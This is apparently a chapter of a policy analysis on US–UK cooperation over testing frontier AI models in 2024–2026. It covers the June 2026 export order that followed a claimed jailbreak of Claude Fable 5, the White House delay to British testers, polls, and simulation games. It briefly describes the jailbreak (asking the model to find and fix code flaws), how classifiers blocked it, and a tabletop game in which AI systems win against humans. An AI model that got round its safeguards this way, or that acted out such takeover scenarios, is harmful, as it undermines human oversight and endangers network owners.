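| Year | Joint research published | Models or products both tested | Changes that developers credited to either institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Two pre-deployment reports and a trial exercise with Singapore | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, Llama 3.1 | None named in the summaries of the joint tests |
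| 2025 | Study of agent hijacking | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent | Fixes to ChatGPT Agent and OpenAI's biological safeguards, and new safeguards at Anthropic |
| 2026 | Study of the hijacking competition | 13 models in the competition | Unclear from public documents |

The American and British institutes published two joint pre-deployment reports within a month in late 2024 but none in 2025, after the change of administration. Their cooperation did more to change products in 2025, however. The new administration's priorities may explain the shift away from detailed reports, but workload may also explain it, since a long report takes staff away from the next model and developers were releasing models faster. Results also become riskier to publish as models become more capable. The United States missed two of the network's exercises, which is a clearer sign of reduced interest,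 though in work with many countries rather than with Britain alone.

The record for 2026 is even harder to interpret. ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November, so a shortage of joint papers may not mean that the two institutes had stopped working together.

Outsiders also cannot see how many days of access each institute received, which warnings the institutes passed to each other, or how often a developer rejected their advice. Some of the most important exchanges are probably classified. AISI withheld its biology results in both 2024 tests, and experts from the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, helped assess o1's hacking abilities.

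## The disputes of 2026 over access to American models

Developers and governments seldom publish the terms of AISI's access to models, so outsiders learn most about those terms from disputes. Two became public in 2026. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to two new models. In September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Each restriction ended within three weeks of becoming public.

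### The export order of June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's briefing for businesses. Anthropic released Fable to the general public with strong protections against misuse for hacking, and provided Mythos, which had fewer protections, to far fewer customers. This arrangement works only if users cannot jailbreak Fable, meaning get round its safeguards.

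| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | A well-known figure claims on X to have jailbroken Fable 5 | Public post |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and Anthropic disables both models worldwide | Anthropic's statement, and an unnamed US official |
| 13–14 June | Britain lobbies for an exemption | Press reports |
| 15 June | Anthropic and the Commerce Department hold talks without agreement | Unnamed people briefed on the talks |
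| 16 June | Reports appear that Britain has "zero chance" of an exemption | One unnamed source |
| 26 June | Washington lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations | Letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models | Anthropic's statement |

American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". The June order covered foreign nationals in every country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Commerce Department can impose a control on a single company by letter, without first publishing a general rule, as it did in 2022 with Nvidia's best AI chips.

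The June order made no exceptions for Britain and other close allies, although even the abandoned chip rule of January 2025 had favoured them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier American export control on a particular frontier model.

Anthropic could not easily obey the order by blocking only foreign users. Other companies build its models into their own software, so a request may reach Anthropic from a program in Ohio on behalf of an employee in Leeds. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a worldwide shutdown as the easiest way to comply on a shared cloud service, so Americans lost access too.

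The government cited national security but gave Anthropic no details in its letter. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable that could have given ordinary users some of Mythos's hacking abilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read code and fix the flaws in it. A demonstration that Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

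Anthropic contrasted this with a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking skills. No tester had found one for Fable, although the company expected somebody eventually would. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, developers would have to stop releasing new models.

The company had a commercial interest in this argument, but outsiders could check its comparison with GPT-5.5. The government may have had intelligence that it could not put in a letter. A request to fix code can also help an attacker, because a model must find a flaw before it can fix it, and finding the flaw may be all the attacker needs.

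The order's design is harder to defend than its motive. American criminals can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign criminals can, yet the order itself allowed every American to keep using Fable. It excluded British testers at AISI, who had helped test Fable's safeguards by attacking them in the weeks before the launch. A rule aimed at the jailbreak would have covered users of all nationalities until Anthropic repaired the safeguards. Officials most likely used export law because Congress had given the government no specific power to recall an unsafe AI model. Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block unsafe releases, provided the process was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

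### Britain asks for an exemption

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House to restore British access. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) and *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) both report that Britain had "zero chance" of special treatment. Both took the phrase from the Telegraph, which attributed it to one unnamed source, so the evidence of a refusal is weaker than the number of headlines suggests.

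Later events support the report, because Britain regained access to the models only when everyone else did. American officials had also indicated that they were more likely to lift the restrictions globally than to exempt particular allies. The order also covered citizens of the other G7 allies, and the United States made no exception for them.

The refusal is better evidence than the original order of how much the alliance is worth. Officials who wrote the order in a hurry might have forgotten about allies, but by 16 June they had heard Britain's request and apparently still intended to treat Britain like any other foreign country.

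Koopman describes fears in Britain of an American "kill switch" over technology that British businesses depend on. The order strengthened the argument for sovereign AI, but several European governments joined Pax Silica while the restrictions were in force.

Anthropic's negotiations with the Commerce Department ended the ban. Talks on 15 June, which Lutnick joined remotely for part of the time, were unsuccessful. On 26 June he wrote to the company that the two sides had made significant progress, and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards for assessing the security of AI models. Selected American organisations could use Mythos 5 again from that day. Four days later the department lifted the controls, and Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic then began restoring both models worldwide.

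Fable returned with a new classifier, a program that screens users' requests. The classifier blocked the technique that prompted the order in more than 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure covers only one technique, so it does not show how well Fable would resist a new one.

The screening also made Fable less useful. The software blogger paddo (2026) explains in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that a classifier in the restored Fable passed the hardest tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, which led many users to think that Anthropic had made Fable less capable. A government worried about hacking would have accepted this result, but one trying to help American industry would have had little reason to want it.

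AISI also regained access quickly. Less than four weeks after the ban ended, it was testing Mythos 5 without cyber filters in the exercise that accidentally reached real people.

### The White House gains a say over releases

Until the summer of 2026, American developers decided who got early access to their most powerful models. Anthropic gave a few partners access to Mythos through a cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak.

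In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the Trump administration had begun to decide which companies and other organisations could have the latest models. The report, which ChinaTechNews.com reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also said that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict its release of GPT-5.6. A White House official replied that the government does not provide approvals for private companies' releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, interpreted the change as a transfer of power from technology companies to the government.

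Both the report and the denial could be accurate. When a government has just shut down a product by letter, companies have good reason to ask what it wants before they release the next one, so it does not need a formal approval system. Informal control is also harder for an ally to challenge, because there is no published rule to object to and no official responsible for hearing objections.

The new policy affected American companies as well as foreign ones. That week the White House also launched a clearinghouse where government and business would deal with cyber vulnerabilities. These measures look more like an attempt to manage a dangerous capability than a policy against allies. But AISI's agreements with developers became less dependable once developers had to consider the White House's wishes before keeping them.

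### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which again shared the same weights. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and Jones both describe the release as the first for which Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release testing.

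AISI could not make up for the loss by testing Fable 5.1 as a customer, because only Anthropic could remove its safeguards.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations | Anthropic's announcement |
| 9 September | The press reports that AISI did not test it | Press reports, and AISI's director later acknowledged the lack of access |
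| 22 September | Prime Minister Andy Burnham meets President Trump as Britain announces a defence AI deal | On the record |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | On the record |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House's request | A senior US official and another person, both unnamed |
| 25 September | A British official confirms Politico's report to Bloomberg | Unnamed official |
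| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that Washington has reversed the decision | Press report |
| 12 October | Britain's AI minister announces that AISI will keep its early access | On the record |

Politico reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told the newspaper that the aim was to secure American systems first, but also said the request was made "because they're American companies" and called it "our policy with every new frontier model". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) links the request to American concern about cybersecurity after a series of incidents.

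It is unclear when the White House made the request. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that it prompted Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *США уступили Британии* (2026), gives the same order of events but dates the American decision to late September. That date cannot be right if the request led Anthropic to leave out AISI, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks earlier. Either the White House made the request by 1 September and the press found out later, or Anthropic left AISI out for another reason and the general request followed.

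Jones reported on 9 September that AISI had tested OpenAI's Astra model, but this does not settle the matter. The White House may not yet have asked OpenAI to hold models back, or American agencies may already have finished with Astra.

The official's claim about "every new frontier model" also looks doubtful. The US government and AISI both tested Fable 5's safeguards in the same few weeks before its launch in June. A rule that the United States tests first might have existed by September, but there is little sign of one in the spring. The official may have meant only that the United States reviewed every model, not that allies always waited for the results.

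The White House had asked for a delay, though some headlines called the request a ban. A delay can have the same effect as a ban. If American agencies need three weeks to examine a model and the developer releases it on the day they finish, AISI gets it at the same time as the public. CAISI's small budget and loss of staff made a long wait more likely, unless other agencies did most of the work.

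*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that AISI would not get to test the models that the two companies launched on 22 September. But the models were already on the market when Politico published the article, so AISI had mainly lost the chance to test them before release. Its investigation of the July incident later gave it a closer look at Opus 5.5 than ordinary customers get.

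Neither company was known to have a legal duty to comply with the request. Kommersant reports that they did not object, and Stan reports that Anthropic declined to comment. After the June order, Anthropic had a strong incentive to cooperate with Washington even without a formal instruction. AISI had no comparable way to hold Anthropic to their arrangement.

### What changed in October

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he said Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure this. The Telegraph attributed the result to Narayan's lobbying, while he attributed it to an AI summit held with King Charles that had brought ministers and company heads together.

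These explanations are plausible, but they all favour Britain, and ministers like to take credit for diplomatic successes. The American side offered no public explanation at the time. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the change, The Straits Times reports.

American policy was also changing for other reasons. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. American developers had recently signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement on self-regulation. Officials with a better view of what the companies were doing may have felt less need to keep British testers waiting. American agencies may also have finished reviewing the models that worried them most. The order of events fits all of these explanations.

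Narayan's announcement left unclear whether American agencies would still go first, how many days AISI would have, and whether developers would remove the safeguards from their most dangerous models. Butcher writes that the restored access also covers Google DeepMind, although Politico reported that the September request concerned only OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Straits Times describes the change as allowing developers to share models with Britain without running afoul of the administration. If that is accurate, Washington allowed American companies to share their models but did not give AISI a right to access them. Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

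AISI's work since then suggests that it did get real access. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz 2026), a review published two days later, lists a section on AISI's testing in Anthropic's technical report on the model, so the institute must have had the model by launch and almost certainly had it earlier. The section is in the chapter on alignment, which concerns whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

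Anthropic also widened access to Mythos for its customers. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company invited organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for the new version through its verification programmes.

There is also good evidence that AISI had access to OpenAI's models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no planted route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI had been testing in July, never succeeded. AISI tested all three without their cyber safeguards, so OpenAI must have given it special access, whether or not AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

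These results also show why a delay of a few months matters. A tester who had studied only GPT-5.6 Sol would have badly underestimated what the next generation could do. In April, the best model had only just managed to complete AISI's attack on a small, weakly defended network.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) includes no results for an Anthropic model, though AISI wrote that it expected to test other companies' frontier models in future. A restriction on Mythos could explain the omission, but AISI may just not have had time to test it. Comparable results for Mythos 5.2, with its cyber safeguards off, would be better evidence that Britain had regained everything it lost in September.

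### Security, ownership or leverage?

Three motives could explain American behaviour in these disputes: ordinary caution about security, a belief that the United States has first claim on American models, and a wish to gain something from Britain in return for access.

The evidence for a security motive is strongest for the June order. It came two days after a public claim of a jailbreak, and the government lifted the order after Anthropic improved the safeguards. The July access controls affected American companies too. The September request also has a sensible security explanation. If a new model can find weaknesses in government software, the United States would want to repair its own systems before anyone else could use the model to find them.

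This explanation does not justify every part of the policy. Washington could have kept the June models from the public and still shared them with a few vetted British testers, but it refused any British exemption. In September it was not obvious that AISI posed the greatest risk of a leak. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that the companies themselves could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. AISI's testing incident in July was a reason to demand better precautions, but the unnamed official did not mention it in the remarks Politico published.

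The October reversal is also hard to interpret. If officials feared that British testing endangered American systems, they should have wanted a repair or a new precaution before giving way, as they did in June. They may have obtained one privately. If they did not, the original danger was probably less serious than the request implied.

The phrase "because they're American companies" is the most direct evidence for a claim of national ownership. Kommersant reports that Trump had also objected to "globalist" organisations interfering with American models. The sequence of events also fits such a claim, since the June order divided users by nationality, American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, and only they received Mythos 5.1 at its launch.

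But one remark by an unnamed official is limited evidence. The official may have been explaining why the White House could make the request, since it has more influence over an American company than over a foreign one. The official also gave a security reason in the same conversation. And if the administration had firmly believed that allies must always wait for access, it would probably not have changed its mind within weeks.

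A weaker version of the ownership claim is consistent with the reversal. Washington may be willing to let Britain test American models as long as everyone understands that the United States decides. Nothing either government announced in October contradicts this, and it would explain why officials were prepared to restore access in practice without promising it for the future.

The fact that the companies were American does not mean that the government acted in their commercial interest. The June order forced one of them to withdraw a product from its customers and gave foreign buyers a reason to look for other suppliers. It was a very poor way to increase AI exports, if that was the administration's aim. The September request did the companies much less harm, and had some commercial value for them if they wanted to avoid British criticism before a release. However, there is no evidence that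 they asked for it, and their earlier cooperation with AISI suggests that they did not.

Washington could have made access conditional on any of its many demands, including those over the digital services tax and online safety rules, and the theory of chokepoints predicts that it would.

The published accounts of the two disputes contain no American demand, British concession, or threat linking model access to something else, so they do not support the explanation that Washington was using access to put pressure on Britain. In June Washington treated all foreign countries alike, which suggests that it was not singling Britain out, and it told Britain that a separate deal was unlikely. The bargain it did make was with Anthropic, which promised to help with security standards.

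Britain made no obvious concession in October either. The digital services tax and the Online Safety Act remained in force. According to Butcher, Narayan was due to give a speech the day after the reversal became public, warning that developers could not be left to regulate themselves. A minister would be unlikely to say that if Washington had just made him promise to keep quiet about regulation. Britain may or may not have made a secret concession.

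The defence deal, which Britain announced two days before Politico published its report, is weaker evidence of leverage than its timing suggests. A government trying to increase the pressure on its ally might have withheld the deal, but signing it could also have made the request easier to accept. More importantly, the public learned of the request on 24 September, but officials may have made it earlier. If they made it before the release of Mythos 5.1, the coincidence reflects when the request leaked to the press.

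Security best explains the June order, although the order was a crude way to protect it. A mixture of security and ownership best explains the September request, and the evidence for leverage is weakest. These motives need not have been part of a single plan. The Commerce Department issued the June order and the Office of the National Cyber Director made the September request, while parts of the administration were competing for control of AI policy. One office may have been worried about hacking while another wanted to establish who was in charge.

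In the two disputes, Washington cut off every foreign user of two models within hours and got at least one developer to leave out a British agency, apparently without a legal order. Close allies therefore had no reliable exemption from American restrictions in 2026. Both interruptions were short, unlike the break after the McMahon Act. This fits Snyder's prediction that disputes will recur without a final break, but two episodes under one president are too few to confirm it.

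The two disputes cannot show how often Washington restricts access, because the public hears only about restrictions that somebody reveals. Anthropic was at the centre of both, so some of what happened may reflect its own relationship with the administration. The disputes also cannot show what would happen if Britain published a finding that seriously damaged an American company, or passed a law that Washington disliked. Neither had happened when the White House made its September request, although AISI's report on its July exercise had embarrassed Anthropic.

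### Cryptographic weaknesses

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments, private messages and government communications. The companies had told the US government about the weaknesses and restricted access to the findings.

It is not publicly known whether anyone told Britain or other allies before the news came out. Sharing this kind of knowledge may matter more than sharing access to models, because an ally can begin to replace a weak encryption method only once it knows about the weakness. British banks and government departments use many of the same encryption methods as American ones.

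The silence is weak evidence that Washington did not warn its allies. The National Security Agency and GCHQ, its British counterpart, have worked together for decades, and they would have good reason to keep such a warning secret while they looked for a solution. But a warning passed between intelligence agencies may not reach AISI, whose testers would need to know what kind of weakness to look for in the next model. The two governments could reduce the uncertainty by confirming when allied agencies received the warning, without publishing technical details.

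## Opinion polls and simulation exercises

American and British officials settled the access disputes of 2026 mostly in private. Opinion polls show what people in allied countries wanted from the officials, and simulation exercises let researchers watch people make similar decisions in a fictional crisis.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries. Pew, an American polling organisation, questioned 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, and 3,605 Americans in March. It asked how much they trusted the United States, China, the EU and their own country to "regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". The table gives the percentage who had "a lot of" or "some" trust.

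| Respondents in | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 57 | 56 | 37 | 24 |
| Canada | 64 | 57 | 33 | 17 |
| France | 47 | 47 | 21 | 17 |
| Germany | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| Australia | 65 | 59 | 30 | 15 |
| Japan | 41 | 43 | 41 | 7 |
| South Korea | 55 | 53 | 58 | 21 |
| United States | 44 | 43 | 44 | 13 |

British respondents trusted the EU, which their country had left, far more than they trusted the United States. South Koreans were the exception among these allies, perhaps because they rely on American troops for their defence. But the Japanese also rely on American troops, and only 41% of them trusted the United States (another 27% were not sure).

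Pew finished its interviews more than a year before Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models, so that order did not cause the distrust. General political views explain some of it. In every country surveyed outside the United States, people who liked the United States were more likely to trust it on AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025). In Britain, 46% of people on the right trusted it, against 29% on the left. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) report in *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* that in most countries, supporters of the governing party trusted their own country more to regulate AI. None of these questions required respondents to know about AISI.

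The wording of the question probably matters as well. dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI* reports, citing Stanford's AI Index, that only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. Pew's figure was 44%, but Pew named the country instead of its government, and some people may trust the United States more than they trust its current government.

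Pew asked the public about regulation, so its results do not show whether people want their governments to test models together. A Briton who distrusts American regulators might want AISI to examine American models for that very reason. Pew did not survey the officials who decide on access, and outsiders learn their views mainly from speeches, leaks and the decisions themselves.

### Safety against speed

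*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five American polls by Fox News, CBS News with YouGov, Quinnipiac University, AP-NORC, and The Economist with YouGov.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
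| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should American AI companies do about the speed of research and development? | 55% stop or slow down |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, keep the current pace, or move faster? | 77% stop or slow down |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the United States developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast |
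| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |

CBS and Quinnipiac polled about a week apart, and their results differed by 22 points, much more than sampling error would explain. Quinnipiac's question, unlike CBS's, included a reason to wait. People can also think AI is moving too fast without wanting companies to slow down. A majority of Republicans in the Fox, AP-NORC and Economist polls said AI is moving too fast, but only 41% of Republicans told CBS that companies should slow down or stop.

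In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans wanted companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that similar shares of both parties gave high priority to keeping AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called this extremely or very important, while just under half said the same about competing with China. When American officials cite China as a reason not to slow down, they are appealing to an aim that many voters rank lower. But respondents could call every aim important, so they did not have to choose between them. The poll also does not show whether they would support a treaty or want Britain to see new models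 early.

British answers vary even more with the question. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024) reports that, given a direct trade-off, 43% wanted Britain to develop AI responsibly at the expense of speed, while 39% wanted it to move fast and stay at the frontier. But Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* (2025) reports a YouGov survey of 2,344 adults in which 87% backed a law requiring developers to prove that a system is safe before releasing it. Such a law is easier to support when the question includes no trade-off.

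Sponsors also choose questions that suit them, though the results may still be accurate. ITIF, an American think tank that generally favours light regulation, found that 56% of Britons wanted policymakers to move cautiously before passing new laws. ControlAI, which campaigns for strict limits, worked with YouGov and found that 74% would make AISI a regulator (*2025 Poll Results*, 2025).

Opinion has probably hardened since then. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes growing concern after a series of warnings about the technology. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants.

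### Reliance on American technology

*Almost Two-Thirds of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds* (Scott, 2026) reports on a March 2026 YouGov survey of more than 1,000 people in each of France, Germany, Spain, Italy and Poland. About 60% thought it a good idea to replace American services such as email, data storage and payments with European ones, and 13% thought it a bad idea. Asked whether this could be done, 41% called it unrealistic and 40% realistic. Germans were the most doubtful, with 51% calling it unrealistic.

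A month later, YouGov asked five European samples what mattered most when they chose a technology provider, allowing up to two answers (*European Political Monthly Survey Results*, 2026). At least 40% of each sample picked price. Between 4% and 14% picked a headquarters in the EU or an allied country, and some of those respondents may have counted the United States as an ally. Many Europeans seem to favor the idea of leaving American suppliers more than doing it themselves.

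TechRadar's *Brits are turning their backs on US Big Tech* reports that 74% of people in Britain are concerned about Europe's reliance on American apps and 57% would switch when possible. The survey came from Proton, a Swiss company that sells alternatives, and the YouGov results are a reason to doubt the 57%. The polling company Focaldata finds that British voters see control over technology as part of national security, and that distrust of the US government hurts the reputation of American companies.

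The wider relationship has cooled as well. Donaldson (2026), in *More than 2 in 5 Britons think UK 'too close' to US*, reports a YouGov poll in which 43% of Britons wanted cooler relations with the United States and closer ties with the EU, while 18% wanted to be closer to the United States. The question was not about AI, and someone who wanted cooler relations could still want AISI to keep its access to American models.

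### How a policy exercise works

In a policy exercise, each player takes a role, such as a national security adviser or the head of an AI company, often with private information and aims that conflict with other players'. The organisers describe a crisis. The players discuss it, bargain and decide what to do, and an umpire works out the consequences using fixed rules, dice or personal judgement. The umpire tells the players what has changed, and the next round begins. After the last round, the players discuss why they acted as they did.

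A simulation exercise can reveal options that nobody had considered, but its ending depends heavily on what the umpire believes. Suppose a new American model can break into hospital networks, and in the first round the American team withholds it from all foreigners. The British team could ask for an exemption, offer something in return or approach France. If the umpire then announces that criminals have used a weakness British testers would have found, the Americans will probably regret their decision. But if the umpire announces a leak from the British testers, the same players will learn the opposite lesson.

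### Races, crises and missing allies

Intelligence Rising is a game about a race to build advanced AI, with teams for the American and Chinese governments and for developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version that its designers had already run 30 times. They wanted to use it to identify critical decisions and gaps in research, educate players and promote "shared visions for beneficial AI". Because the game is partly meant to persuade players of the value of cooperation, any cooperation in it is weaker evidence that they would have cooperated anyway.

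The game's facilitators later reported on their experience of 43 sessions over four years. International agreements were a recurring result, as were doubts about whether they would hold. Races between the teams made the simulated world less stable, much as the race model predicts. The only governments in the game are those of the United States and China, so it is more informative about rivals than about allies.

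RAND, an American research organisation, runs exercises about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* describes hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. RAND's Rich Girven says one team held 52 two-hour sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios and logging more than 1,400 player hours. That averages 13 or 14 players a session.

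In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain that each scenario combines an immediate crisis for the United States with a sign of larger changes to come. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four sessions in which the players acted as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and recommended a response to the crisis.

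All the players take American roles, so if one suggests consulting the British government, someone has to guess what it would say. The format suits RAND's purpose of preparing the US government, but it cannot test whether an ally would accept a delay, demand something in return or look for another partner. The newer *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) recommends monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities, earlier warning of biological threats and more intelligence work. Allies could help with all of these, but the recommendations are for American preparedness.

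*AI National Security Scenarios* is based on a day-long exercise that CIGI, a Canadian think tank, organised in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. Participants from government, academia and business spent part of the day in smaller groups. An event like this lets Canadian officials start from Canada's own interests and work out what they would do if Washington did not consult them.

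One player represents Europe in the AI Futures tabletop exercise, alongside players for the leading AI companies, the AI safety community and the AI systems. In one session, the organisers made the American government unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In another, they gave those qualities to China, which had much less leverage than the United States, and the AI systems won easily. The organisers decided each government's attitude in advance, so the sessions don't show how likely Washington is to want a pause. The European player was supposed to behave as people expect Europe to behave, so the role is a poor test of what Europe would do.

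None of these exercises can show how likely a real government is to respond in a particular way. If three of RAND's four Robot Insurgency groups had chosen the same response, that would not mean a real government had a 75% chance of choosing it. The groups faced the same invented crisis and had no voters, lobbyists or investors to answer to.

### Attitudes, games and the events of 2026

Quinnipiac began its interviews on 24 September, the day Politico reported the White House's request about British testers. In the poll, 86% of Americans said they wanted independent safety standards. At the time, the US government was delaying one of the few independent bodies able to test frontier models. The government's action did not necessarily conflict with public opinion, since respondents may have had an American body in mind. There is no sign that polls influenced the reversal in October.

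Party politics helps explain why public opinion had so little influence. AP-NORC found that 23% of Americans trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Politicians have less to fear from ignoring voters on AI if those voters do not think the other party would do better.

British governments have followed public opinion on some subjects but not others. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) describes the public as sceptical of American technology companies, particularly on tax and safety. Britain kept its digital services tax, and in June 2026 it banned under-16s from using social media, although the American embassy had warned of the burden on American companies. It has been far more cautious on frontier models and has not made AISI a regulator, which most Britons in ControlAI's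 poll wanted. The House of Lords Library (2026) notes that Britain has no explicit strategy for digital sovereignty and combines some capacity of its own with international collaboration. Ministers also agreed September's defence AI deal even though more than twice as many Britons wanted cooler relations with Washington as wanted closer ones.

The exercises match events in some ways. Players in Intelligence Rising made agreements that might not last, and the agreements governments signed in 2026 were mostly statements of intent. However, players can accept a pause without losing sales, and no government accepted one in 2026. The June export order also resembled a decision by a committee that included no allies, but a two-hour exercise would probably have missed both the worldwide shutdown and the quick reversal, and might well have ended with the allies still cut off.
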